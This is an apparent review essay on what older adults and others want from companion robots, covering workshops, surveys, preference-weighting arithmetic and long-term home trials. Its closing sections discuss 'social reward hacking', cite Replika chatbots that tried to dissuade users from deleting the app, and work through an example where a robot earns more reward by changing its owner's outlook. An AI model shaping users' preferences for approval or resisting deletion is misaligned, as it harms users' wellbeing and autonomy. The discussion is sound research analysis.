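All eight participants were academics, mostly with technical expertise in mental health technology, and no end users with social anxiety took part. The list therefore shows what specialists think would help. Poprcova and colleagues say the next step is to include users with social anxiety.

The story may also have suggested some of the answers. In it, Tim worries that people will notice he is behaving as he practised with the robot, and one group then gave high importance to the risk that users would be less able to act naturally. The marks also need careful interpretation, because participants gave them to ideas and not to values. The note "Is robot feedback even good?" was a question, but the researchers turned it into two values, meaningful feedback and acceptance, which both received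 the note's high rating.

The workshop produced a design problem that a set of cards probably would not have. One group wanted the robot to play different characters who could trigger a user's anxiety, and asked how to keep those characters within safe boundaries. A robot that never made Tim uncomfortable would be useless for practice, so keeping him safe cannot just mean keeping him comfortable.

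Ostrowski, Harrington and colleagues (2021), in *Personal Narratives in Technology Design*, took much longer and paid attention to what people said when they strayed from the question. They worked for a year with 28 Americans aged 70 to 94, in seven stages that included interviews, making art and hosting a robot at home. The robot, Jibo, has an expressive face on a screen and a body that can sway or look down. The researchers searched the transcripts for stories, which they defined as accounts with a beginning, a clear point and an end. They found 229 candidates and kept 29.

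One participant had thought that Jibo, a "plastic toy," had no relevance to life, then looked at the clock and found that two hours had passed. The participant asked Jibo trivia questions and graded the answers: one for satisfactory, two for inadequate or wrong, three for a refusal. Jibo got a bad mark for describing Anne Frank as a Dutch diarist and giving dates without saying that she died in the Holocaust. The participant did not object to the facts Jibo gave, but wanted a companion that knew what mattered about Frank's life. A coder could miss this by filing the complaint under competence.

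Another participant described a family member putting in eye drops and began to imagine a robot summoning her. Partway through, the participant called the idea inhumane and decided against the robot, preferring that the family speak to one another. Asking people what a robot should do in the bedroom makes it harder for them to answer that it should not be there.

Living with Jibo seems to have improved people's feedback. At the start, participants struggled to list what they wanted from a robot they had never used. One said at the end that "just talking about it wouldn't have been the same thing". This supports the designers who prefer to build something first, although these participants lived with an existing product, not a prototype of the robot they were helping to design.

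Stories explain why somebody wants something but give little idea of how many people want it. The researchers chose the 29 stories partly because they showed how participants' views on robot design had formed, so the share of stories on a subject mostly reflects that choice. All 28 participants were white, 26 had a college education, and each needed a home internet connection to host the robot. Ostrowski and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Many projects also can't spare a year for this kind of study.

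### A person working the robot

A team can also let people try a robot before finishing it. In a Wizard-of-Oz trial, a person does what the robot's software would eventually do, often without the participants knowing. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) uses this method to test a robot arm. It follows published guidelines for such studies, which call for reporting what the operator did and what went wrong as well as what the robot could do.

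*Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) used the method in the homes of six families with 13 children. Two experimenters set up the robot, then went outside and operated it from a vehicle, using the robot's sensors and two cameras. For about an hour, the family did whatever they liked with the robot around. The experimenters then came back, showed the family clips of the session and asked about them. The families could so discuss how a robot behaved in their own homes before anyone had written the software for that behaviour.

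A hidden operator can use human judgment that the robot may lack. Suppose the operator hears a visitor arrive and stops the robot from mentioning its owner's back pain. The owner will be pleased, but the team will have learned only that people like tact. To learn what it can build, the team has to limit the operator to information the robot could detect and rules it could follow. Hiding the operator also creates a privacy problem, because people confide in robots. A participant might tell a machine things she would never knowingly tell a stranger sitting in a car outside, so even a study of whether a robot can keep secrets could expose hers to the operator.

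### Turning answers into weights

All these methods can leave a team with more wishes than one robot can satisfy, so some researchers try to measure how much each value matters. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and care recipients about the social value of care robots and drew ten values from their answers. Experts from the care and robot industries, not the care recipients, then ranked these values using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which builds a ranking by comparing two items at a time. The experts placed technological innovation near the top and autonomy lower down.

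The arithmetic is simple if the answers are consistent. Suppose a resident compares autonomy, safety and company. She considers autonomy twice as important as safety and four times as important as company, and safety twice as important as company. Give company one share. Safety then gets two shares and autonomy four, which makes seven in all, so the weights are:

- autonomy: 4/7, or about 0.57
- safety: 2/7, or about 0.29
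- company: 1/7, or about 0.14

Her answers are consistent because 2 × 2 = 4. If she had said that safety was three times as important as company, her first and last answers would imply that autonomy was six times as important as company, not four times as she had said. No set of weights can match all three answers. A common compromise is to take the geometric mean of each value's ratios to all the values, including itself, and scale the results so that they add up to one. For autonomy, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. The resulting weights are about 0.56 for autonomy, 0.32 for safety and 0.12 for company. When the answers are consistent, this method gives the original weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

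The number of comparisons grows quickly. For n values there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three values need three comparisons but the 22 from the nursing home would need 231. Many people also find it hard to say whether safety is twice or three times as important as company. It is easier to ask which of the two they would choose and to work out the weights from many such choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for this, gives the probability that somebody chooses value i over value j:

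P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of the two values. With the resident's weights, the chance that she chooses autonomy over safety is (4/7) / (4/7 + 2/7) = 4/6, or 2/3. By the same formula, she would choose autonomy over company four times in five. Researchers normally work in the other direction and estimate the weights from people's choices. If people choose autonomy over safety in 20 cases out of 30, the odds are two to one, and the model gives autonomy twice the weight of safety.

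Under the model, a value with twice the weight of another is chosen over it two times out of three. But someone who calls autonomy twice as important as safety might choose it every time, so weights based on stated ratios can differ from weights based on choices, even for the same person. The model also fits badly if people's preferences are circular, as when they choose autonomy over safety, safety over company, and company over autonomy.

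Researchers can also ask people to choose between whole robots. In *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), each participant made eight choices between two AI-generated pictures of care robots. The robots differed in style, size, way of moving and the room they stood in, with three options for each, which allows 81 robots and 3,240 possible pairs. The method, called conjoint analysis, uses people's choices to estimate how much each feature influenced them. People don't have to put numbers on their preferences, but the method can only test what a picture shows, which leaves out qualities such as discretion. An image generator might also give robots with legs friendlier faces, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the appeal of the faces to the legs.

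### What the weights hide

A two-thirds chance of choosing autonomy over safety can describe different groups. Each resident might choose autonomy on two days out of three, or two-thirds of the residents might always choose autonomy and the rest always choose safety. The first group needs a robot that notices which one a resident prefers that day, while the second might need only a setting that each resident chooses once.

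An average can also match nobody's view. Suppose the five residents in the Swiss home had each called autonomy four times as important as safety, and the eight caregivers had each said the opposite. The geometric mean of the 13 ratios is about 0.73, which gives autonomy a weight of 0.42 and safety 0.58. This looks like a mild preference for safety, though all 13 people have strong preferences. The average favours safety only because the researchers interviewed more caregivers than residents.

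People who agree on what matters may still want different robots. In the design workshops reported in *Robots that Evolve with Us* (2025), a 73-year-old man chose a wheelchair-like base for his robot to preserve his independence. A 71-year-old man designed a walking partner that would keep to his pace and tell him what it noticed along the way. Both men might give mobility a high weight, but a team that had only the weights would not know which robot each man wanted.

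A robot that made decisions by adding up weighted scores, with 4/7 for autonomy and 1/7 for company, would give up one point of autonomy for anything more than four points of company. The resident never agreed to that exchange, and she may think that no amount of pleasant conversation makes up for a robot that won't let her leave the room.

Comparing values in pairs can also make a conflict look harder to resolve than it is. The resident who wants to walk back from therapy alone might accept a robot that lets her go and tells a caregiver she is on her way. That would preserve most of her autonomy and much of her safety, but a questionnaire that asks her to choose between the two doesn't let her pick this compromise.

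## What have people said they want?

Most researchers show people a robot, a film or a list and ask what they like, and few ask them to give up one value for another. In more than twenty years of this research, some wishes have turned up almost every time. Others depend on which robot people saw, the wording of the question or who answered it.

### An assistant rather than a friend

For *What is a Robot Companion* (2005), Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues questioned 28 students and staff at the University of Hertfordshire. Each had just spent a session in a mock living room with a PeopleBot, a human-sized research robot that looks plainly mechanical. Just under 40% liked the idea of having a robot companion at home, while 82% liked having computers there.

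Participants could pick several roles for a future home robot. An assistant came first (79%), then a machine or appliance (71%) and a servant (46%). Fewer than 18% wanted a friend, and none of the older participants did. Almost everyone wanted the robot to vacuum, but only 11% wanted it to look after their children.

People who gave these answers might still have welcomed a robot's company. Dautenhahn and colleagues note that no robot then on sale could do what a human friend does, and that roles such as friend are the hardest to specify in advance. Participants presumably had trouble picturing a robot friend too, because "friend" leaves open almost everything that would make the robot good or bad company, whereas a robot that vacuums is easy to imagine. A team that designed its robot to match the percentages would build an assistant, partly because an assistant is easier to describe.

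Participants agreed more about the robot's qualities. About 90% wanted it to be predictable and 71% wanted it to be controllable, while only one person said it should not be controllable. Everyone wanted it to be considerate, and 86% wanted it to be highly considerate. This last result doesn't help a designer much, because hardly anyone would ask for an inconsiderate robot.

When asked what a considerate robot would do, people began to disagree. Most (85%) thought it should pay attention to what they were doing, but 15% wanted it to pay no attention. On offering help, 37% wanted the robot to try to find out whether they needed any, while 41% wanted it to wait quietly, a difference of about one person in a group this small. So everyone could support a requirement that the robot be "considerate", and the team building it still wouldn't know whether it should speak.

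Respondents were also more likely to want the robot to communicate in a human-like way (71%) than to behave (36%) or look (29%) like a human. Those with no experience of robots wanted more attention from it than those with some. The age groups that Dautenhahn and colleagues list stop at 55, so the survey is weak evidence about the preferences of the older people who now own most companion robots.

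### What people choose from a list

Later questionnaires reached more people, but their results depend heavily on the options offered. *Needs and Preferences of Middle-Aged and Older Adults in Taiwan* reports a 2018 survey of 273 people aged 45 and over, 240 of whom gave usable answers. Participants watched a film about different types of companion robot and then chose the functions they wanted. The most popular category was skills and recreation (88%), which included juggling, dancing, singing, telling jokes and reading the news. It was followed by housework (77%), chatting and other interaction (67%), health monitoring (61%) and safety monitoring (60%).

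In *Social Companion Robots to Reduce Isolation*, Ghafurian, Ellard and Dautenhahn (2021) surveyed Canadians online during the pandemic, 102 in 2020 and another 132 in January 2021. The respondents, whose average age was about 34, chose games most often and dancing least often from the list of tasks. The Taiwanese figure combines people who wanted a dance with people who wanted to hear the news, so dancing on its own might have been just as unpopular there.

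The Canadians also chose which features mattered to them. They most often picked a robot that would recognise them and one that would need little maintenance. "Not making mistakes" came last, behind showing emotions and behaving in a way they liked. Ghafurian and colleagues suggest that social abilities might matter even more than freedom from mistakes. Perhaps they do, but people may also have left "not making mistakes" unticked because they assume that any product they buy will work. Participants did not have to say whether they would accept a few wrong medication reminders in return for a robot that greeted them by name.

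The list did not include discretion or calmness, and Ghafurian and colleagues acknowledge that the choices they offered may have affected the results. A few respondents added their own suggestions. One wanted "a kind personality", and another wanted the robot to remember her or him and build on a relationship. The phrase "recognizing you" might cover that second request, but it could also describe a camera that only matches a face to a name, which would not satisfy that respondent.

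The mix of people in a survey also affects which robot is most popular. In Taiwan, the animal-like body was the favourite overall, but men preferred the adult human form (43%, against 34% for the animal), while women preferred the animal (41%, against 25% for the adult). Women made up 72% of the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, the animal's lead would have been about four percentage points instead of nine. In Canada, where respondents could choose more than one form, the human-like robot received 110 votes and the animal-like one 92.

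Age made a larger difference to whether people wanted monitoring. Among Taiwanese respondents aged 45 to 54, 72% wanted the robot to monitor their health and 71% their safety. Among those aged 65 and over, who are the most likely to be monitored soon, the figures were 49% and 50%.

*User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots*, the newest of these surveys, covered 199 people in China in the summer of 2025, 89% of them aged 45 to 64. The paper describes them as prospective users and acknowledges the shortage of older people, which makes the results harder to interpret. Some 71% wanted the robot to monitor vital signs, and 61% wanted monitoring at night. If opinion in China varies with age as it does in Taiwan, people over 65 would probably be less enthusiastic. The survey also included few people who might be lonely, as 92% lived with a spouse and only one person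 lived alone. This matters because lonelier people in the Canadian surveys said they were more likely to buy a companion robot.

The Chinese survey's main question was how people would like to interact with a robot. About half were willing to use each of three methods: voice (50%), visual interaction (51%) and affective interaction (53%), in which the robot picks up signs of emotion and adapts to them. Fewer chose gestures (37%), sensors that read muscle activity (15%) or a brain–computer interface (12%). The paper's abstract names voice and vision as the favourites, although affective interaction was slightly ahead. The top three differed by only six people, so they are best treated as level.

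The enthusiasm for affective interaction is also hard to interpret. Only 87 people said they had heard of it, but 106 were willing to use it, so at least 19 were willing to use something they did not claim to know. The paper takes this as a sign of latent demand for robots that respond to emotion. That may be right, but the description may simply have sounded pleasant. Some respondents worried that a robot would misread their feelings and seem mechanical, which is a concern about how well the robot would respond to emotion rather than whether it should try.

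The wording mattered for functions too. "Personalized companionship" attracted 85% of the Chinese respondents, close behind learning (88%), while "emotional listening" was among the less popular choices, even though it is hard to imagine a good companion that doesn't listen. The paper suggests that unclear labels, doubts about usefulness and concerns about trust and privacy may explain some of the lower scores. The difference between the 85% and the 18% of Hertfordshire respondents who wanted a robot as a friend doesn't show that robot friendship has become popular, because the Chinese question was about a service and the Hertfordshire question was about a relationship.

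### Company without orders

Interviews can show what people object to. For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (2021), Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues visited 16 Australians aged 65 to 89 who lived alone. They asked each person about human company, then showed them three videos, each about a minute long and featuring a different robot. The robots were ElliQ, the talking tabletop robot; Vector, a toy-like vehicle on tank treads; and Biscuit, a furry robot dog that neither talks nor gives reminders.

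People's feelings about ElliQ often matched their feelings about visitors. Beth, who was lonely and sat in her front yard hoping to chat with passers-by, thought ElliQ would break "the silence of the day". Stephanie disliked the idea of having something like another person in the house. Craig complained that the robot talked all the time.

People objected more to ElliQ's suggestions than to its chatter. It can suggest a walk or a call to family unprompted, which Lisa called nagging. Brianne said she might take an axe to it if it kept interrupting and telling her what to do. She liked Biscuit because she could pick it up, drag it around and be in charge. Others resented the help itself. Jerry had taken on odd jobs for a café to get out of the house, and he feared that a device that switched the lights on and off would make him lazier.

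Carmen imagined a visitor catching her talking to a robot and deciding that she was losing her mind and it was time for her to move on. ElliQ's video presented the robot as an aid to independence, but for Carmen, being seen with it could put her independence at risk. Changing the robot's manner would not remove that worry, because it depends on what the neighbours think of people who talk to robots.

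Coghlan and colleagues group several objections under dignity, but these objections call for different changes to the robot. Stephanie found Vector patronising because it was a children's toy, so a more adult design might have helped. Craig felt that ElliQ underestimated his intelligence, which is a problem with what the robot offers to do. Gwen rejected Biscuit because she would have to pretend to be happy with something false. She had avoided putting on a front with people all her life, and a more realistic dog would probably have made this worse.

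*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* offers an answer to Craig's complaint. People in its workshops wanted a robot to talk actively when its owner was alone but stay in the background when she had other people around. When she was lonely, it should ask follow-up questions and encourage her to say what was troubling her. During a game with friends, it should listen quietly, and it could talk to her about the evening after they left. They also wanted it to remember the names and ages of relatives, have its own opinions and sound happy about good news.

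They also wanted control over its memory. The robot should check who was speaking before it began a conversation, and its owner should be able to make it forget a difficult episode with the family. However, a robot that listens quietly to a card game also learns about the other players, who may not know it is listening and must rely on the owner to delete what it learned about them.

The paper presents shared themes but doesn't count how many people held each view. The discussions also used scenarios from daily life, which probably encouraged people to ask for whatever would suit them. Still, the distinction between being alone and being in company is useful, and a questionnaire that asked only whether a robot should be talkative would have missed it.

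Many participants in the Australian interviews preferred Biscuit, but it is unclear why. They might have liked it because it was furry, resembled a dog or couldn't tell them what to do. The presentation may also have influenced them, since they saw Biscuit last, after the more assertive ElliQ, and in a warm BBC news report rather than an advertisement.

Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, come closer to separating a robot's body from its abilities. In 2023 they invited 13 people aged 60 to 70 into a living room simulated on a panoramic screen at the University of Manchester. Each person tried two of four devices with the same abilities: House, a voice with no visible body; Alexa, the smart speaker; Kitty, a robot cat; and Ziggy, a humanoid. Participants asked, for example, whether they had taken their asthma medicine, and called for help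 after an imaginary fall. The devices also spoke without being asked, sometimes tactlessly. One interrupted a participant who was unwell in the bathroom to raise a concern about dehydration. Another remark was about how often the person had been to the toilet.

Pemberton and colleagues identified four roles from the interviews and sorted them by whether a person was open to a relationship with the device and whether the device seemed to support or reduce the person's autonomy.

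| | Seems to reduce the person's autonomy | Seems to preserve the person's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Person is open to a relationship | Carer: Kitty, Ziggy | Pet: Kitty, Alexa |
| Person is not open to a relationship | Warden: Ziggy, House | Tool: Alexa, House |

Every device appears in two cells, so choosing a robot's body does not settle its role. Alice compared Ziggy to a remote carer with her best interests at heart, but also wanted it to be less "in your face". The body still made a difference, because Kitty could give the same reminders as Ziggy, yet nobody's comments led the researchers to class it as a warden. This suggests Biscuit's appeal in Australia did not come only from its silence.

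The evidence is thin, though. Only seven people were assigned to Ziggy, and everyone reacted to a simulation in a single session. One of the harshest comments on Ziggy, that it was "creepy", came from Peter, whom the paper lists as having tried only House and Kitty. The paper also defines autonomy inconsistently, at one point as the independence people expect from the device and later as the independence the device leaves to the person. The grid makes sense only with the second definition.

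People were clearer about being interrupted. Jenny didn't want a device to nag her. Another participant said she would need a lot of control over how readily it spoke up, and Benjamin said he would accept only so much watching. Pemberton and colleagues recommend letting users choose a device's appearance, manner and role, and requiring their explicit agreement before it monitors them. They present this last point as advice for designing a warden. But a device that monitors people only as they have agreed, and otherwise leaves them alone, sounds more like a tool, and "warden" is more useful as a name for what people are afraid of getting.

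### Where the answers agree

The table compares the main qualities. Most of the entries in its last column come from interviews and workshops, because the questionnaires mainly recorded what people chose. Someone who leaves a box empty on a questionnaire may dislike the quality or may never have thought about it.

| Quality | Who asked for it | Who rejected it or set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | Everyone questioned by Dautenhahn and colleagues | Nobody, but they disagreed about whether the robot should offer help or wait |
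| Controllable | 71% of the same group; Brianne and Carmen, interviewed by Coghlan and colleagues | One person in the Hertfordshire group |
| Familiar with its owner | Canadians surveyed by Ghafurian and colleagues; people in the Swedish workshops | The workshop participants also wanted to delete what it had learned |
| Ready to start a conversation | The workshop participants, for times when the owner is alone; Beth in Australia | Lisa, Brianne and Craig in Australia; Jenny, interviewed by Pemberton and colleagues |
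| Emotionally responsive | 53% of people in the Chinese survey; the workshop participants | Some Chinese respondents feared that it would misread them |
| Human-like in appearance | 29% in Hertfordshire; 30% in the Taiwanese survey, for an adult form | A participant in Manchester who found Ziggy's movements threatening |
| Animal-like in appearance | 39% in Taiwan; many of the Australians | Gwen and Stephanie in Australia, who objected to the pretence |

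Control is the most dependable of these wishes. People asked for it in a university questionnaire in 2005, in Australian homes and in a simulated flat in Manchester, although they had seen very different machines. In the Swiss nursing home, autonomy also came before care. The wish for a robot that knows its owner also recurs, as recognition, memory, personalised companionship and, in the Swiss home, individuality. Designers can rely on these two wishes more safely than on any single percentage, but both come from adults and may not hold for children.

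People agree much less about what form the robot should take. The two groups of older people in the Bradwell studies differed over whether a robot pet should talk. Coghlan and colleagues describe an Israeli study in which older people rejected robots that pretended to be friends or pets. Pemberton and colleagues cite Coghlan's interviews as evidence that older adults prefer tools or pets, but the Australians interviewed were less united than that suggests.

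People disagree most about whether a robot should pretend to be sentient. One of the Canadians insisted that it must keep up the illusion, since "otherwise it is a tool, not a companion". Gwen would have refused the robot because of that pretence. A robot that pretended half the time would suit neither of them, and asking more people would show only how many there are on each side.

Even the two dependable wishes can conflict in a single person. Sarah, a 66-year-old in the Australian study, called ElliQ fantastic and said she would buy a robot like it because it would give her someone other than herself to talk to. She also said that handing things over to it would mean losing control, and that she didn't need someone sitting in the room telling her what to do. Both remarks are useful to a designer, but her answer to a survey question about whether she wanted a proactive robot would have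 reflected only one of them.

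## Do people's answers predict what they will value later?

Sarah gave those two opinions of ElliQ after watching it on video for only about a minute. Much of the evidence on what people want from a companion robot comes from similarly brief encounters. According to the review *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots*, first impressions are often positive, but older people's preferences may change drastically once they have a robot at home.

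### Six months with a talking rabbit

For *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk put Karotz, a 30-centimetre rabbit-shaped robot with movable ears and an internet connection, in the homes of 21 people between October 2012 and May 2013. It played the radio, read out the news and weather, and gave reminders. The researchers also had it say phrases at random to make it seem more alive. They interviewed each person up to six times, from two weeks before the robot arrived until six months after.

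Before they lived with Karotz, people compared it with machines they already knew. A 27-year-old woman thought of it as "some type of tool, media-player like", that might also work as an alarm clock. After six months, most remaining participants said they appreciated the robot's sociability more than its usefulness. A woman of the same age and household type, probably the same person, said she would regret it if she "did not have him anymore". A team that relied on the first answer would have focused on the robot's practical functions and overlooked its sociability.

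However, only 18 people were left after two weeks, 13 after two months, and seven for the last interview. Some of those who dropped out had stopped using the robot. People who found its chatter pointless had more reason to leave, so the change in the group's views may partly reflect who stayed. Participants who completed the study could also keep their robot, which gave those who liked it another reason to stay.

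The same researchers placed 70 robots in homes for six months and studied why people rejected or abandoned them. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, but later needs a relevant function for people to keep using it. This seems to contradict what the seven remaining participants said about sociability. Possibly people without a use for the robot left, and those who had found a use for it also came to enjoy its company. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), by the same three researchers, lists both usefulness and social presence among the factors that mattered after adoption.

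Two later studies followed older people living with talking robots. Lee, Yun and Park gave 41 people a Hyodol, a soft doll with more than 10,000 recorded lines (*Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, 2024). Nagata, Satake and colleagues followed five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis (*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, 2026). Each woman had a RoBoHoN, a small robot that holds simple conversations.

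| Study | Robot and time at home | Who stayed with it | Why people gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Graaf and colleagues | Karotz, six months | 7 of 21 still gave interviews | It fell short of their expectations |
| Lee and colleagues | Hyodol, four months | 24 of 41 kept it | Too busy for it in the first week; later, its noise and recorded messages |
| Nagata and colleagues | RoBoHoN, 18 months | 4 of 5 wanted to keep it | Repetitive conversation |

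RoBoHoN did best, but that result comes from only five women, who had tried the robot for two to five months before the 18-month period began.

An early usability test of Hyodol, a companion robot doll, would have revealed little about who would keep it. One woman who returned the doll had found it almost too easy to use, with nothing to learn. She also said, "I adored Hyodol at the beginning. But it repeats the same words." After four months, people who kept the robot and people who returned it gave similar ratings for usability (4.66 and 4.30 out of 5). Their ratings for warmth and competence differed much more (4.59 from those who kept it and 3.17 from those who returned it), although the paper's abstract says there was no significant difference. These ratings don't show that warmth predicts who will keep a robot, because people gave them at the end, when they may already have decided.

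Many people turn down the chance to try a robot. *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Hudson, Ungar and colleagues, 2020) describes an offer of a free robotic cat or dog to older Americans who had reported loneliness. Of those who responded, 277 accepted and 3,660 declined, so the study's findings about users come from about 7% of respondents. A few of the 20 people interviewed said they interacted with the pet because they had agreed to. The programme had also phoned participants twice a week for four weeks to encourage them.

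### Why the answers change

Part of the problem is that someone who has never thought about robot companions has no settled preference to report, so she puts one together as she answers, from the question, the options and whatever comes to mind. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people do this even with simple gambles. They often choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, then put a higher price on the gamble they rejected. The people questioned at Hertfordshire had no experience of a robot friend to draw on.

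People answering questions about old age also have to imagine themselves as someone else. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, some older people rejected the humanoid robot for now because they were healthy and wanted to do things for themselves. One would have passed it on to somebody with dementia. A family caregiver thought that an older relative who absolutely needed the robot would be ready for a nursing home. These answers are partly about becoming dependent, so they may not predict well whether someone would enjoy talking with Pepper.

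Novelty inflates early enthusiasm. The novelty of Karotz lasted about two months, and most people took longer than that to settle into regular use. Many trials are too short to get past this period. According to *The impact of encouraging utterances*, researchers haven't agreed on a definition of long-term interaction, and one proposed minimum is three sessions on three consecutive days.

People may soon lose interest in the features that first appeal to them. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families soon used a home robot's jokes and dances less, but kept using its core activities for longer. Jokes and dancing belonged to the most popular category in the Taiwanese survey, so the survey may have overstated their long-term appeal. But the families thought the jokes had helped them bond with the robot and establish routines, so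 removing every feature that people tire of might make them give up on the robot in the first week.

Some of the benefits fade too. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which Hyodol reduced depressive symptoms at three months but not at six. Four of their own five participants had lower loneliness scores after four months. All four scores had risen again by month 18, though they were still below where they started. With so few people and no comparison group, nobody can say how much of these changes was due to the robot.

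People's experiences with a robot also change what they want from it. One woman looked after her RoBoHoN, and once left a cooling agent beside it after a comment about the heat. When the researchers replaced it with an identical-looking model, its count of days since first activation restarted, which confused her. Before she had the robot, she probably wouldn't have asked for one that counted their days together.

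Evidence of this kind is scarce for robots that use large language models. According to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), much of the research on long-term use of robots in public places predates conversation based on these models. In homes, *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot that stayed with each of ten families for eight days. Some studies of screen-based chatbots have lasted longer. *The impact of encouraging utterances* summarises a 12-week study in which 25 users of the app Replika grew more trusting and disclosed more. In another study, 22 adults renegotiated their artificial companion's role and boundaries over a month. If language models fix the repetitiveness that put people off Hyodol and RoBoHoN, more owners will probably keep using their robots long enough for the relationship to change what they want.

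### Worries that people don't act on

Two of the five women with a RoBoHoN had misgivings about being observed. One sometimes felt "watched", but she made the robot a cushion and wanted to keep it after 18 months. The other raised privacy concerns together with her daughter, but she wanted to keep hers too. Researchers who study online behaviour use the term "privacy paradox" for this mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do.

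The women could only keep the robot as it was or lose it, so they may have kept it despite serious worries. A person can dislike having her voice sent to a company's servers and dislike an empty flat even more. Her choice shows which she minds more, but not whether she would have preferred a robot that processed her speech at home.

Owners may also stop noticing a robot's microphone without having decided that they are happy with it. One Karotz owner said that after a while "you are not fully conscious of him anymore". Two cases can't show how common this is, but they are a reason to keep a stated worry on the list of requirements even when people go on using the robot.

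### One evening, six readings

A designer who wants a robot to do what its owner wants has to decide what "wants" means. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes six possible meanings, which can lead to quite different robots.

Suppose Ruth, a lonely widow, asks her robot to talk to her all evening, every evening. She used to phone her sister most evenings, but after two months with the robot she has stopped.

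| The robot follows Ruth's | Meaning | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Talk all evening |
| Intentions | What she meant by the request | Keep her company, but check whether she meant to skip the call |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Talk all evening and stop mentioning her sister |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly | Tell her how her evenings have changed, and act on what she would then want |
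| Interests | What is good for her | Encourage the call, and perhaps talk less, if losing touch harms her |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | Respect her choice, be honest with her and consider her sister too |

Instructions and revealed preferences are the easiest to follow, because the robot can hear a request and a developer can count phone calls. But Ruth's behaviour is ambiguous. She may have grown less fond of her sister, or she may lose track of time in a conversation and notice at half past ten that it is too late to ring. A system that learned only from her choices would treat these cases alike.

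Serving Ruth's interests avoids that mistake but risks a worse one, treating her like a child. A robot that fell silent at eight to make her use the phone would be doing that, and Australians such as Lisa objected to far gentler prompting. The robot might also be wrong about what is good for her. If her sister spent every call criticising her, Ruth might be better off without the calls.

Informed preferences are appealing because they leave the decision to Ruth, or at least to a better-informed Ruth. But nobody can observe what she would want under ideal conditions, so the designer has to guess, and he can easily attribute his own opinions about sisters to her.

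Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these elements. For Ruth, that might mean a robot that talks when she asks, mentions once that she hasn't rung her sister for a fortnight, offers to place the call, and accepts her answer. This assumes that the robot doesn't influence her answer.

### When the robot shapes the approval

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Developers usually specify what a person wants, then use her feedback to judge whether the system provides it. This works best if her wishes are stable and come from outside the interaction. A companion can change both her wishes and how she judges it. After months with a robot that always listens, Ruth may find her sister's interruptions annoying and so want their calls less. She may also rate the robot more highly because she has grown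 fond of it. In both cases, the developer would see her satisfaction rise.

Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to shape users' preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of users' long-term wellbeing. A system trained to win approval may learn to flatter people because flattery works, even if nobody intended it. Their main examples come from screen-based systems, including Replika chatbots that tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. A robot could influence its owner in the same way, and its physical presence could add to the effect.

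The closest experimental evidence about robots concerns children. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used Qrobot, a commercial robot. Families were randomly assigned to keep the robot or give it up for eight weeks. Children who kept it were less anxious. Those who lost it improved more in social motivation, understanding of emotions and empathy towards other people.

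*Beyond Usability* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, reports final social motivation scores of 30.21 for children who kept the robot and 37.22 for those who lost it, after similar starting scores. One mother said that her son retreated to play with the robot when guests came. The scores came from parents, who knew whether the robot was still there. Parents may also have played more with their children after it was gone, and the researchers didn't measure how the children spent their time. The trial shows that comfort and contact with other people can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't prove that a robot would draw Ruth away from her sister.

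Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) treat the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, a system in situation s takes action a and receives a reward R(s, a), a number that measures how good the result is, and the function R stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's current outlook, and write the reward as R(s, a; θ). The system's actions can now affect the next θ, and therefore how the person scores later results.

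Suppose Ruth scores each evening out of ten, and a month of all-evening conversation changes her outlook.

| Score for one evening | No robot | Robot stops at eight for the call | Robot talks all evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her original outlook | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| By her changed outlook | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Suppose the developer adds up the satisfaction Ruth reports each night. Over 300 evenings, a robot that stops talking at eight leaves her outlook unchanged and scores 300 × 8 = 2,400 points. A robot that talks all evening scores only 3 points a night for the first 30 nights but 9 a night afterwards, for a total of 90 + 2,430 = 2,520. The robot therefore scores higher by changing her outlook, although by her original outlook the 300 evenings of talk are worth only 900 points.

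The developer could instead score everything by Ruth's original outlook, but that would also rule out welcome changes. The woman who expected a media player later took pleasure in Karotz's company, and this method would never count that pleasure. A stricter standard allows the robot to do something only if Ruth would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, whichever possible outlook she had. In the table, stopping at eight meets this standard, but talking all evening does not. However, if one of her possible outlooks includes a dislike of all robots, nothing the robot could do for her would meet the standard.

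Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Limiting how far ahead a system plans gives it less reason to spend a month winning Ruth over, but the system may still change her by accident.

### Friends change people too

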